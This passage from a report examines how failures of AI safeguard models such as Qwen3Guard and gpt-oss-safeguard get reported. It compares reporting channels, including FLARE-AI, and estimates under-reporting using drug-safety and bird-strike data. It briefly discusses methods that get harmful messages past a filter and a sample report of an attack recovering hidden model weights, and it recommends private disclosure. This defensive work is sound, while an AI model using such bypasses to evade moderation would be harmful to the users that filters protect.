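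The faults in these threads were easy to notice, such as a filter passing a request for bomb-making instructions or giving every message the same label. But whoever installed the invented Model A would think it was working, because it catches English messages and returns a believable mix of verdicts. The people who post on these pages also tend to be the ones who install models, while a volunteer moderator, who sees the individual messages that get through, may not have an account.

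Few of the visible threads are about wrong verdicts. On 27 August 2026, the page that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, keeps for the smallest Qwen3Guard model listed nine threads from the previous eleven months. Six were edits to the documentation or labels, and one advertised an unrelated model. The other two came from users. One, from about November 2025, was titled "Unsafe categories", and the other, from about January 2026, was about a template error in vLLM. Only the second title includes the exact model and the engine, and neither title includes a policy.

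The pages for other models look similar. Hugging Face's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page showed 11 threads soon after the model's release in 2024. Nine were closed, and the two open ones were about downloading the model and getting access to it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* demo, a web page where visitors can try the smaller model, had a count of 24 on 9 December 2025, including at least one change to the demo's code. A few days earlier, Hugging Face's *OpenAI* page showed that OpenAI staff had recently been active in two threads about gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. One was about streaming, and the other's title was an insult to OpenAI's chief executive. On OpenAI's own forum, the topics visible in the open-models section in late November 2026 included a request for another open-weight release and a question about which laptop to buy. None of the visible topics was about a gpt-oss-safeguard failure.

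Users may be more active on GitHub, where they opened four issues in the 30 days before 28 April 2026, according to *Qwen3Guard by QwenLM*, SourcePulse's summary of the project's activity. SourcePulse rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive", but the rating is automatic and so is weak evidence that nobody answered. The issue count also does not separate reports of content the model missed from installation problems.

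Published tests found many errors in Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and nobody knows how many deployers use either model, so these numbers don't show that the models rarely fail. The threads are better evidence of what a useful report contains. MarktHart's list of software versions gave Meta a setup to reproduce, while jamie-de's complaint needed a follow-up question. None of the three Llama Guard posts included a policy, but a report about gpt-oss-safeguard would need one.

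### Developers' forms and bug bounties

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) systematically compares 12 of the more formal reporting systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). The others are Mozilla's 0DIN, the security bodies CERT/CC and CISA, MITRE ATLAS, and four projects that collect AI incidents or flaws. For each system, the paper records what it accepts, which information it collects and what happens to a report afterwards. The comparison does not include issue trackers or hosting-site discussions.

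The developers' forms accept reports only about the developer's own systems, and three of the four are for security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's security form is part of a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security faults in OpenAI's infrastructure and products. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories. Its reward programme accepts three of them, and Google sends content violations elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues found that bounties often exclude content problems.

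A missed message in Portuguese is therefore an awkward fit. The teenager in the invented example was not attacking anything, and Model A was running on the forum's own computer. A trick that makes a safeguard model pass any message would be a stronger candidate, but a developer could still object that its own infrastructure was never at risk. Mozilla's 0DIN may suit such a case better, since it takes reports about any company's AI system and coordinates between the reporter and the company.

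Bounties can cover ordinary failures if the organisers design them to. Longpre and colleagues describe an event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 where participants received model cards setting out the intent and scope of what they were testing. Participants had to support their reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. That arrangement would suit safeguard models, because one wrong verdict proves little about a model that is only meant to be right most of the time. But it would exclude a moderator who has one misjudged message and no time to test several hundred more.

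### Security coordination centres

When a software fault affects several companies, a coordination centre can inform them all and help them agree on when to publish it. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, does this for software in general and has begun to do so for AI. This could be valuable for open-weight models, since a fault in the original model may also be present in derivatives whose makers have never spoken to each other.

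CERT/CC expects reports to describe a vulnerability, and its form has 13 required fields. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, collects reports of security incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure, and requires 18 to 20 fields. MITRE ATLAS, run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, focuses on deliberate attacks against AI systems. Its form is the longest of the twelve, with 53 fields, 15 of them required.

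The boundary between a weakness and a vulnerability is less clear for a filter than for most software. If Model A misses Portuguese messages about self-harm, anyone who learns this can use Portuguese to post encouragement to self-harm. In that sense, almost every consistent miss is a vulnerability. But if deployers reported every miss to CERT/CC, they would overwhelm an office that exists to coordinate urgent repairs. It makes more sense to send it only reliable ways of defeating a filter, particularly those that work on several models.

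### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) collect accounts of harm involving AI. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also accepts reports of flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. Wei and Heim explain that all three invite submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that searches the web for media reports and classifies them. It has also proposed a common reporting framework, but the framework has no public form. Some governments, including the Dutch government, use the framework to share information internally.

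AVID is probably the best fit for Model A. It accepts reports about any system and requires only six fields. It sorts entries under security, ethics and performance, so a reported failure does not have to involve an attacker or an injury. But the survey found no process at AVID for forwarding reports to affected developers, so the moderator would have to tell Model A's maker separately.

Databases that rely on news reports face a more basic difficulty. Suppose a newspaper wrote about the invented teenager. The article would name the forum and might mention that it screened messages automatically. To connect the event with Model A, the journalist would have to find out which model the forum used, whether that model received the message and what the policy required. That information is in the forum's logs, which the forum may have legal reasons to keep private. A database editor working from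 the article could record only that the forum had failed to protect a child.

Chatbots present the same problem. If a chatbot gives a young person dangerous advice, the headline names the chatbot. A separate safeguard model may have checked the reply and approved it, but neither the user nor the journalist would see that. Patients can usually read a drug's name on the packet, but hardly anyone outside a platform knows which safeguard model it runs.

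Most misses never become news, and false alarms are even less likely to, because a person whose post disappears may not know that a model removed it. A search for safeguard models in these databases will therefore find few cases, however often the models fail. Researchers could look through existing entries for events that a filter should have stopped and ask the companies what happened, but this would only produce leads, not a failure rate.

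Incident databases would benefit from more contributors with inside knowledge. Wei and Heim point out that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society, and that independent databases often lack the detail people need to learn from an incident. By contrast, they note, an American directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections. Engineers can identify which part of a dam failed, and the equivalent contributors for a safeguard model would be its deployers, who can check their own logs.

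### Five problems with the existing forms

Longpre and colleagues combined their survey with interviews and demonstrations and arrived at five problems.

- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms, and fewer still knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Basic terms also differed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and nine had a route to making a report public.
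- **Knowing what each channel accepts.** Some take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they classify harms under different schemes. Staff cannot easily transfer a report from one system to another.
- **Collecting the right information.** The forms ranged from 7 fields, in OpenAI's bug bounty, to 53 in MITRE ATLAS. Most recorded only the name of the model, or left further details to a free-text box. Developers said they also needed the version, the way the reporter had reached the model and the reporter's location, which can determine which laws apply.
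- **Passing reports on.** Eight systems had some process for sharing reports, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish them or share them with competitors. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google had a field for whether the problem was already public, which affects how urgently a developer must act.
- **Handling illegal material.** Only the AIID gave guidance on child sexual abuse material within its reporting process. Google had a separate route for illegal content.

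A form with more fields does not necessarily cover more kinds of information. The OECD's framework covers 21 kinds with 29 fields, while MITRE's covers 19 with 53. A long form can also be manageable if most of it is optional, and the OECD makes only seven of its fields compulsory. None of the survey's categories includes the exact model file or the inference engine, though the developer of a downloaded model would often need to know both.

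### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues responded by building a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. Between June and August 2025 they showed early versions to 49 experts from 32 organisations and asked what to change. Security researchers tried the form on real flaws they had found earlier. The people reporting flaws generally wanted fewer questions, while those receiving the reports wanted more detail.

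In response to their comments, the team made contact details optional, added an "unknown" choice for people who could not identify the model, and put definitions of technical terms next to the questions. It also replaced the phrase "real-world incident", which people found ambiguous, with a question about whether harm had already occurred.

The listed organisations include several that publish safeguard models, among them OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, as well as Thorn, which works on child safety. None is a small forum or a group of volunteer moderators, so it is hard to tell from the consultation whether someone like the invented moderator could complete the form without help.

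A report starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the system stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the report is about an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30. The reporter can then download the finished report without sending it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system suggests suitable recipients and sends the report by email or through a direct software connection.

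For this to work, the recipients' software has to interpret the report in the same way. FLARE-AI uses JSON-LD, a format that gives each piece of information, such as the affected AI system or the severity, a label with a published definition. FLARE-AI can also convert a report to a recipient's own format, such as CERT/CC's. The sample report that Longpre and colleagues published is about an attack that recovered part of the hidden weights of OpenAI models through OpenAI's paid service. Its unique identifier would let two recipients recognise that they hold the same report.

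The moderator would have some difficulty reporting Model A's failure through this form. The teenager's message stayed visible for nine hours and led to no known injury, so it is unclear whether harm has "already occurred". Because someone could deliberately exploit the weakness, the report would count as either a security incident or a vulnerability, although nobody had attacked anything. If the moderator selected "harms to children", the form would show guidance on child sexual abuse material, because child safety experts had asked for that guidance to cover several related categories.

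Several of the optional fields suit hosted models better than downloaded ones. A session identifier lets OpenAI find a conversation in its own logs, but Model A's developer has no logs from the forum. FLARE-AI also displays the developer's terms of use to help reporters identify a violation, but the relevant rule here is the forum's. The moderator could attach the forum's policy as a file and list the checksum, engine and threshold under the steps for reproducing the problem. Because the code is open source, someone could instead create a version of the form for safeguard models, with fields for these details.

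### What FLARE-AI leaves unsolved

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up their handling or improves coordination. Early trials identified confusing questions, but the participants already knew how to find and report flaws. Several organisations, including CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face, helped design the system, and some have committed to receiving its reports, but it is not yet clear how many will fix anything as a result. The consultation also concentrated on North America and Europe, which is a drawback for a system that should also reach a school platform in Brazil.

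Reporting also has a gap for derivative models. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread when people train a model further, build on another company's service or share training data. When a reporter names a model, the system can automatically suggest its developer, but it has no comparable way to find everyone who has published a compressed copy. A report of a fault that began in a copy may therefore reach a developer who cannot reproduce the fault, and the makers of copies may never hear of one that began in the original.

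FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports. This protects reporters' privacy and gives attackers no single collection to steal, but it means that nobody automatically sees all the reports. If a Portuguese forum reported a failure to the developer and a Brazilian school reported a similar one to AVID, each recipient would have a single case and no reason to suspect a pattern. Drug regulators can look for patterns because they keep reports from many sources together, and some recipient of FLARE-AI reports would still need to do the same.

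Having several places to report failures need not be a disadvantage if someone combines the reports. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in the United States, where at least ten smaller reporting systems supplement the main one. Air traffic service staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. For Model A, a developer's test result could supplement a moderator's account in the same way, if someone recognised that both concerned the same case.

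### Choosing a channel today

The table compares the main options. The counts of form fields come from the survey by Longpre and colleagues, so some may have changed since.

| Channel | Who can see a report | Required fields | Model version | Follow-up | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues and Hugging Face discussions | Anyone, on a public page | Usually a title and text | If the user adds it | Public replies, if anyone answers | No organised process |
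| ROOST discussions | Anyone | None stated | If the user adds it | Replies from members or model makers | Reaches model makers who take part |
| OpenAI's Report Content form | OpenAI | 6–9 | Often only a name or free text | Review by OpenAI | None found |
| Developers' security forms and bounties | The developer and any bounty company; sometimes the public later | 4–9 | Often only a name or free text | Security staff investigate reports within scope | Some have a process |
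| CERT/CC | The centre and affected companies; sometimes the public later | 13 | Often only a name or free text | Coordinates repair and publication | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE and organisations it shares with | 15 | Often only a name or free text | Analysis of attacks | Yes |
| AIID, AIAAIC and AVID | The public, after editors review it | 6–9 | Often only a name or free text | Editors check and classify it | No process found |
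| OECD framework | Participating authorities; news-based monitor is public | 7 | Often only a name or free text | Depends on the authority | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the reporter chooses | 6 | Model and version; no dedicated checksum field described | Depends on each recipient | One report to many recipients |

For an ordinary miss, the invented moderator would probably do best to contact Model A's developer through its discussion page, or through ROOST if the developer takes part there. The post can reuse the sample report without the details about the writer. Sending a copy to AVID could give other deployers a record that does not depend on the developer's page.

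A method that reliably gets any harmful message past the filter should be reported more cautiously, because posting it on Hugging Face would teach attackers as well as warn other deployers. The forum should first send the details privately to the developer's security contact, or to CERT/CC if several models or derivatives are affected. It could still tell other deployers publicly that a weakness exists and suggest a temporary precaution, such as sending Portuguese messages about self-harm to a human moderator.

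## How many failures go unreported

A reporting system collects only the failures that somebody notices and reports. The under-reporting rate is the share of actual cases that nobody reported. No one appears to have measured it for safeguard models, but researchers have measured it in medicine and aviation, with very different results.

### Under-reporting of drug reactions

The best-known figure for medicine comes from Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. They searched for every study that estimated under-reporting, by any method, and found 37 from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of results lay between 82% and 98%.

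To calculate an under-reporting rate, researchers need to know how many reactions occurred. The studies established this through intensive data collection, in which researchers looked for reactions instead of waiting to hear about them. They then calculated what percentage had never reached the local, regional or national reporting system. This search can miss reactions too, in which case the true under-reporting rate is higher. It can also find mild reactions that a regulator has little need to know about.

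The range makes it hard to estimate the number of reactions from the number of reports. At an under-reporting rate of 82%, each report represents five or six reactions. At 94% it represents about 17, and at 98% it represents 50. For a regulator with 100 reports, the true number of reactions might be anywhere from about 560 to 5,000.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions much more reliably than other reactions. In five of the review's general practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%. The median was 85% across another 19 studies that each followed particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

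*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. The reaction is hard to overlook, so most of the unreported cases must have been noticed. Reporting rates were higher in Australia, where staff at one hospital reported 72% of severe skin reactions and staff at several others reported 44% of life-threatening allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs. In the allergy study, though, staff only had to report to their own hospital's system.

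More recent studies compare spontaneous reporting with active monitoring, in which staff check patients for reactions. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* compares the two for cancer drugs in China. Over the same period, active monitoring found 160 reactions and spontaneous reporting found 50. The gap was much wider for mild reactions (95 against 15) than for severe ones (20 against 15). Active monitoring also found reactions 6.5 days sooner on average.

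*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports a far larger gap. The researchers worked for a Mexican drug company and studied two of its eye drops. For the glaucoma drops, they phoned 246 patients in Peru three times over 60 days and recorded 94 reactions, or about 64 for every 10,000 daily doses. Over five and a half years, the company had sold 195 million daily doses in 13 countries and received 75 spontaneous reports. On those figures, there were about 16,600 reactions for every report.

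That number may be too high, because the researchers counted doses sold and acknowledge that patients may not have used them all. But even if patients had used only a tenth, each report would still have stood for more than 1,600 reactions. All 94 reactions in the telephone survey were mild, and 76 of them were eye irritation, which the label already mentions. This explains more of the underreporting, since few people would write to a drug company about eye drops that sting.

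The 75 spontaneous reports were still useful. They covered 36 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 in the telephone survey, and 19 of them described something missing from the label, compared with 3 in the survey. Spontaneous reporting draws on everyone who uses a product, so it can pick up unusual problems that a study of a few hundred people would miss, but it is much worse at showing how common those problems are.

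### The contrast with bird strikes

Most collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which keeps the reports in a national database. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) estimates that 91% of strikes involving commercial aircraft at airports certified for passenger service were reported in 2009–2013, and 93% of those that caused damage. That would make the overall under-reporting rate 9%, compared with 94% in medicine.

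The 91% comes from a 2015 study by the biologist Richard Dolbeer, the same one that Wei and Heim use to show how several reporting systems can supplement each other. An earlier study, Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, shows how much such an estimate can depend on its assumptions. Dolbeer chose 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes and assumed that they reported every strike. They recorded 29.23 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings in 2004–2008. The average for all 522 airports in the study, weighted by traffic, was 11.29. If every airport really had as many strikes as the 27, the reporting rate was

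11.29 / 29.23 = 39%.

This method would make an airport with fewer birds appear to underreport strikes, and it would not count strikes that the 27 airports overlooked. The 39% also covers private aircraft, while the 91% covers only commercial ones, so better reporting explains only part of the difference. Still, studies of data mainly from the 1990s put the reporting rate at about 20%, and reporting has clearly increased since then.

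Bird strikes are easier to report than drug reactions for several reasons. A strike often leaves a carcass on the runway or a dent in the aircraft, and airports employ people to look for both. Airport operations staff filed 63% of the reports in 2024, including reports of carcasses they had found, while pilots filed 18%. The cause is also usually clear, whereas a doctor has to ask whether a rash came from the drug, another drug or the illness. And several people may learn of the same strike. In 2024, the FAA received more than one type of report for 16% of strikes, so a strike could still be recorded if one person didn't report it.

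Small airports show that reporting depends on how the work is organised. They use the same form and database as airports certified for passenger service, but from 1990 to 2008 they reported 23 times fewer strikes for the same amount of traffic. The gap was only fivefold for damaging strikes. Differences in aircraft may explain some of this, but Dolbeer concludes that small airports left many harmless strikes unreported. A volunteer-run forum is probably more like a small airport than a certified one, because nobody there has the job of looking for failures.

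### Why misses are hard to notice

When a safeguard model passes a harmful message, the log shows the same result as for the thousands of harmless messages around it. Before anyone can report the miss, somebody has to read the message, recognise that it breaks the policy and realise that the filter should have caught it.

When a safety model fails to flag a harmful message, the people who see the message often have no reason to complain. A teenager who writes about harming herself is unlikely to report that the model missed it. In a private conversation, the only readers may be an abuser and a child. If the model checks a chatbot's replies, a user who asked for dangerous instructions and received them is unlikely to report the failure.

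A false alarm, by contrast, annoys a user who knows the post was harmless and wants it back, at least where the platform tells people that it has blocked their posts. Deployers will therefore tend to receive more complaints about false alarms than about misses, even if the model makes both errors equally often. A developer who relied on those complaints might make the model more lenient, which would produce more misses and fewer complaints.

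Even when people notice a miss, they may not trace it to the model. Many platforms let readers flag a post, but a moderator who receives the flag will usually delete the post and move on to the next one. Tracing the failure to the model requires first ruling out a bad policy or bad integration, and in a large company the people who could do that may work in a different department from the moderators.

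### From 10,000 misses to six reports

Suppose a hypothetical Model A misses 10,000 harmful messages a month across all its deployers. Every rate in the following table is an assumption. The last, 6%, comes from medicine, where the median under-reporting rate is 94%.

| Step | Assumed rate | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Model A misses a harmful message | | 10,000 |
| Someone notices the message | 5% | 500 |
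| Someone traces the failure to Model A | 20% | 100 |
| Someone reports it | 6% | 6 |

The under-reporting rate in this example is 99.94%. If the developer persuaded people to report every failure they had traced, the count would rise from 6 to 100, out of 10,000 misses. If people noticed every miss but the other rates stayed the same, there would be 120 reports. Either change alone would therefore leave about 99% of misses unreported.

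The 6% borrowed from drug studies is probably too low for the reporting step in the table. The studies compared reports with all the reactions that researchers found, including some that the patients' own doctors had presumably never noticed or never linked to a drug. The 6% therefore already includes losses at the first two steps, which the table counts again. However, doctors have a well-known place to send reports and most deployers of safeguard models do not, which could make the deployers' rate lower. Only a study of deployers could settle the figure.

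Six reports a month is also too few to show a trend. If misses were reported independently of one another, the monthly count would vary between 2 and 11 about 96% of the time by chance alone. A fall from nine reports to four after an update would therefore not show that the update had worked. The reports would probably not be independent, because one diligent moderator might send all six.

### Why report counts are not failure rates

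The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × failure rate × share reported.

The relevant exposure for misses is the amount of harmful content the model has checked, and for false alarms it is the amount of acceptable content. A developer who knows only the number of reports cannot work out the failure rate, because the other two quantities are unknown.

Suppose that Model A's deployers give it 100,000 harmful messages a month. It misses 10% of them, and people report 0.06% of those 10,000 misses, which makes six reports. Suppose that Model B receives 4,000 harmful messages a month and misses half of them, but its deployers are more attentive and report 0.3% of the 2,000 misses. Model B also ends up with six reports, although its miss rate is five times as high.

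Changes in reporting rates over time can mislead in the same way. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) notes that Ghana received 13 reports of drug reactions per million people in 2012 and 126 in 2018. Much of the rise must have come from better reporting, since it is very unlikely that medicines became ten times as harmful in six years.

Bird strikes show that good exposure data alone cannot solve this problem. The FAA knows how many aircraft take off and land. Between 2000 and 2024, reported strikes per 100,000 movements at airports certified for passenger service rose from 12.70 to 41.29, while damaging strikes barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of the birds in the reports fell by 64%, which suggests that people had started reporting strikes by small birds that they would once have ignored. *The National Wildlife Strike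 Database* (Dolbeer, Begier and Weller, 2018) points out that some journalists took the rising totals as a sign of growing danger. However, damaging strikes on commercial aircraft near airports had fallen from 398 in 2000 to 259 in 2015.

A developer of safeguard models could borrow the idea of tracking serious cases separately, since reporting habits should affect them less. But many serious drug reactions also go unreported, which is a reason not to rely on this too heavily.

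Downloads are a poor measure of exposure because the count includes automatic repeat downloads and does not show how much people use each copy. *Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Jernite and Shen, December 2025) reported that gpt-oss-safeguard had more than 40,000 downloads a month and that an image classifier from FalconsAI had 90.5 million. If each model had received ten failure reports, dividing by downloads would make the FalconsAI classifier look more than 2,000 times as reliable, whatever their true failure rates.

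The sales figures in the eye-drop study had a similar weakness, but a patient can use each dose only once. Download counts also don't record language, so they could not show how much Portuguese Model A has checked. Deployers could instead report a monthly range, such as "between one and ten million messages, about a fifth in Portuguese", which would be enough to calculate a rough rate without revealing much about their business. The range would include all messages, not just harmful ones, so someone would still have to estimate the harmful share from a sample.

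### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many failures nobody has found. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If a third are, the first catch probably included about a third of all the fish.

It needs two lists of failures, compiled separately. If the first contains n₁ failures, the second n₂, and m failures appear on both, the estimated total is

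N = (n₁ × n₂) / m.

Suppose the invented forum's moderators find 60 misses in a month through reader complaints. Separately, a volunteer searches the passed messages for Portuguese phrases about self-harm and finds 40 misses, 12 of which the moderators had already found. The moderators therefore found 30% of the volunteer's misses. If they also found 30% of all misses, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. Together, the moderators and the volunteer found 88 different misses, so about 112 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small, and a 95% range would run from about 120 to 265.

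The method takes little work if both lists already exist, but someone has to match the entries. This is easy within one forum because each message has a number. It is much harder between organisations that cannot show each other private messages. Missed matches make m too small and the estimate too high.

A more serious bias usually works in the opposite direction, making the estimate too low. The formula assumes that a miss on one list is no more likely than any other miss to be on the second, but explicit messages are easier both for readers to notice and for searches to find. If this raised the overlap in the example from 12 to 24, the estimate would drop to 100, even though the true number was the same. The estimate also leaves out misses that neither method could find, such as a message in slang that the volunteer does not know, sent to someone who will not complain.

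Dolbeer compared two real lists of this kind, the FAA's database and an engine manufacturer's record of birds sucked into engines. The FAA's database contained 43% of the manufacturer's events from 1990–1994 and 83% of those from 2004–2008. For the later period, Dolbeer's other method estimated a reporting rate of only 39%. The two results are compatible because a bird in an engine is much more likely to attract attention than a sparrow that bounces off a wing. For the same reason, a list of safeguard failures drawn from police inquiries or news stories would make the reporting system look more complete than it is.

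### Audits of passed content

A deployer can also take a random sample of the messages the model passed and have people check them against the policy. This is the most direct way to find misses, because it does not depend on anyone having noticed them. It also produces a rate, since the deployer knows how many messages the sample came from.

The main difficulty is the time an audit would take. The calculation is the same as for rare harms in drug trials. If one passed message in 10,000 is a miss, a reviewer needs to read about 30,000 to be fairly sure of finding any, which takes 83 hours at ten seconds a message. Reviewers would also read private or distressing material, so the forum would need a lawful basis for the audit and some support for the reviewers.

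If the model returns a score, the deployer can save effort by taking more of the sample from messages that scored close to the threshold. Suppose the forum has passed a million messages, 20,000 of them with scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 15 misses, which suggests about 300 in the whole group. They read another 1,000 from the remaining 980,000 and find none, but this is statistically compatible with as many as 2,900 misses in that larger group. The message in the invented sample report scored 0.18, so it would have been there too. An audit near the threshold finds borderline misses but reveals little about the model's confident errors. To look for a suspected weakness in a particular language or subject, the forum would do better to sample more heavily from it.

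Even rare mistakes by reviewers can badly distort the result. If one message in 10,000 is a real miss, and reviewers wrongly judge one acceptable message in 1,000 to be harmful, they will record about ten false misses for every real one. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This adds little work because there are few apparent misses. The second person should also check a few of the other messages, in case the first reviewer overlooked real misses.

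### Volunteer deployers

A small group of deployers could agree to monitor their models in the same way every month. Each would audit a fixed number of messages, record the model file and settings, and tell the developer how much content it had checked. This monitoring would resemble the telephone survey of patients who used the eye drops. The volunteers would find far more failures per message than ordinary deployers report.

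They could also replace the borrowed 6% with a measured figure. If an audit of one platform suggested 400 misses in a month, and the platform's moderators had sent two reports through the usual channel, its under-reporting rate would be 99.5%. Repeating the audit on several platforms would show how much the rate varies.

This would mostly take staff time, perhaps a few days a month for each deployer, plus someone to write the common instructions and combine the results. Large platforms could spare the time, but a forum run by volunteers would probably need to be paid. Without payment, the group would consist mainly of well-staffed companies working in English. They would tend to have clearer policies and newer versions of the model, so their results would make the model look better than it is elsewhere. The organisers should therefore recruit by language and size instead of taking whoever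 applies first. Even then, applying the results to other deployers would require an assumption like Dolbeer's about the 27 airports. Deployers differ in their users and policies at least as much as airports differ in their birds.

### Scheduled tests

The easiest method is to run messages with known correct answers through the model at regular intervals. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, without access to a deployer's data. One project at the hackathon that Chang and colleagues describe tested how models performed when policies or prompts were not in English, particularly in humanitarian work. A similar test could run every month. Most of the work is writing good messages and having fluent speakers agree on the answers. Running several hundred messages after that takes very little time.

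The monthly test should run through the deployer's whole system, where somebody may have updated the inference engine, changed the threshold or installed a compressed copy of the model. Giving the same messages to the same file under the same settings would add little, because the results should hardly change. Some messages should stay the same so that results are comparable, and others should be new each time to cover new slang and subjects. The organisers also need to keep some messages private, because if developers train on the test messages, the scores will improve even if the model is no better with real ones.

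A scheduled test measures how often a model fails on messages that the test's designers thought of. It cannot measure how many such messages real users send, and invented messages tend to be clearer than real ones. Testing Model A on 300 Portuguese messages about self-harm and 300 comparable English ones would probably have exposed the weakness before the forum installed the model. The forum would still have to audit the messages the model had let through to find out how many teenagers' messages it had already missed.

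## Getting people to report

Someone who has noticed a failure and traced it to the right product may still not report it. The median under-reporting rate in medicine is 94%, and researchers have spent fifty years asking doctors, nurses and pharmacists why they don't report.

### Why health professionals do not report

In 1976, the British drug safety specialist William Inman proposed a list of reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins" of reporting. He and others later revised the list, and it now has more than seven entries. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used it to sort the reasons found in 65 studies from 36 countries. The table gives nine of these reasons.

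| Reason | What it means | Share of studies that mention it | Average share of respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what to report, where or how | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Belief that drugs on the market are safe and their serious reactions already known | 46.2% | 28.6% |
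| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Insecurity | Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form | No reporting form within reach when needed | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Legal fears | Fear of becoming involved in a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Belief that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 27.7% | 23.5% |
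| No feedback | No reply to earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

Ignorance of what to report came up in 56 of the 65 studies (86.2%). In those studies, an average of 37.8% of the health professionals who responded gave it as a reason for not reporting.

The two columns rank the reasons differently. Only a third of the studies mentioned the lack of a form, but in those that did, respondents named it about as often as ignorance. Few studies mentioned missing feedback, yet it mattered to 29.4% of respondents in those that did. The ranking in the first column therefore probably depends partly on which questions the researchers thought to ask. Respondents were also explaining their own inaction, and "no time" is easier to admit than "no interest". None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond, who may well be the ones who report least.

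Age, sex and experience made little difference to whether people reported in most studies. This is encouraging, because people's knowledge is easier to change than these traits. However, García-Abeijon and colleagues found much the same reasons for not reporting in an earlier review in 2009.

Patients give similar reasons for not reporting, although the evidence is thinner. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies. Ignorance came up in ten of them, and complacency and lethargy in six each. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, and others had stopped taking the medicine and saw no reason to do more.

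Most of these reasons could apply to the invented moderator. She might assume that the developer of Model A already knows about its trouble with Portuguese, doubt that one message matters, or worry that the forum's own policy is to blame and she will look foolish. Insecurity should be less of an obstacle, because she can run the message through the model again to confirm what it does, though she may still be unsure whether the policy required a flag.

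### Training

Most attempts to increase reporting have taught health professionals what to report and how. *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions*, by Routledge and Bracchi, examines six systematic reviews that together cover 101 publications. The strongest estimate comes from five pooled randomised trials, mainly of education, in which the intervention groups reported 3.53 times as many reactions as the control groups (95% confidence interval 1.77 to 7.06).

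A 3.53-fold increase in reporting can still leave most cases unreported. If doctors report 6% of reactions, the increase would raise that to about 21%. In the earlier hypothetical example, where Model A missed 10,000 messages and its developer received six reports, the same increase would give the developer 21.

Low starting points explain many of the larger increases in reporting. In Rhode Island, a programme of letters, talks and journal articles raised reporting more than 17-fold in two years, but doctors there had sent as few as 31 reports in a year before it began. *Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Costa Santos and Cruz-Correia, 2016) describes a drug safety centre in northern Portugal that received about 43 reports a year per million inhabitants in its first years. The World Health Organization recommends at least 200, so the centre needed almost a fivefold rise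 just to reach the recommended minimum. Similarly, a developer who has received two reports about a safeguard model could announce a tenfold increase once the total reached twenty.

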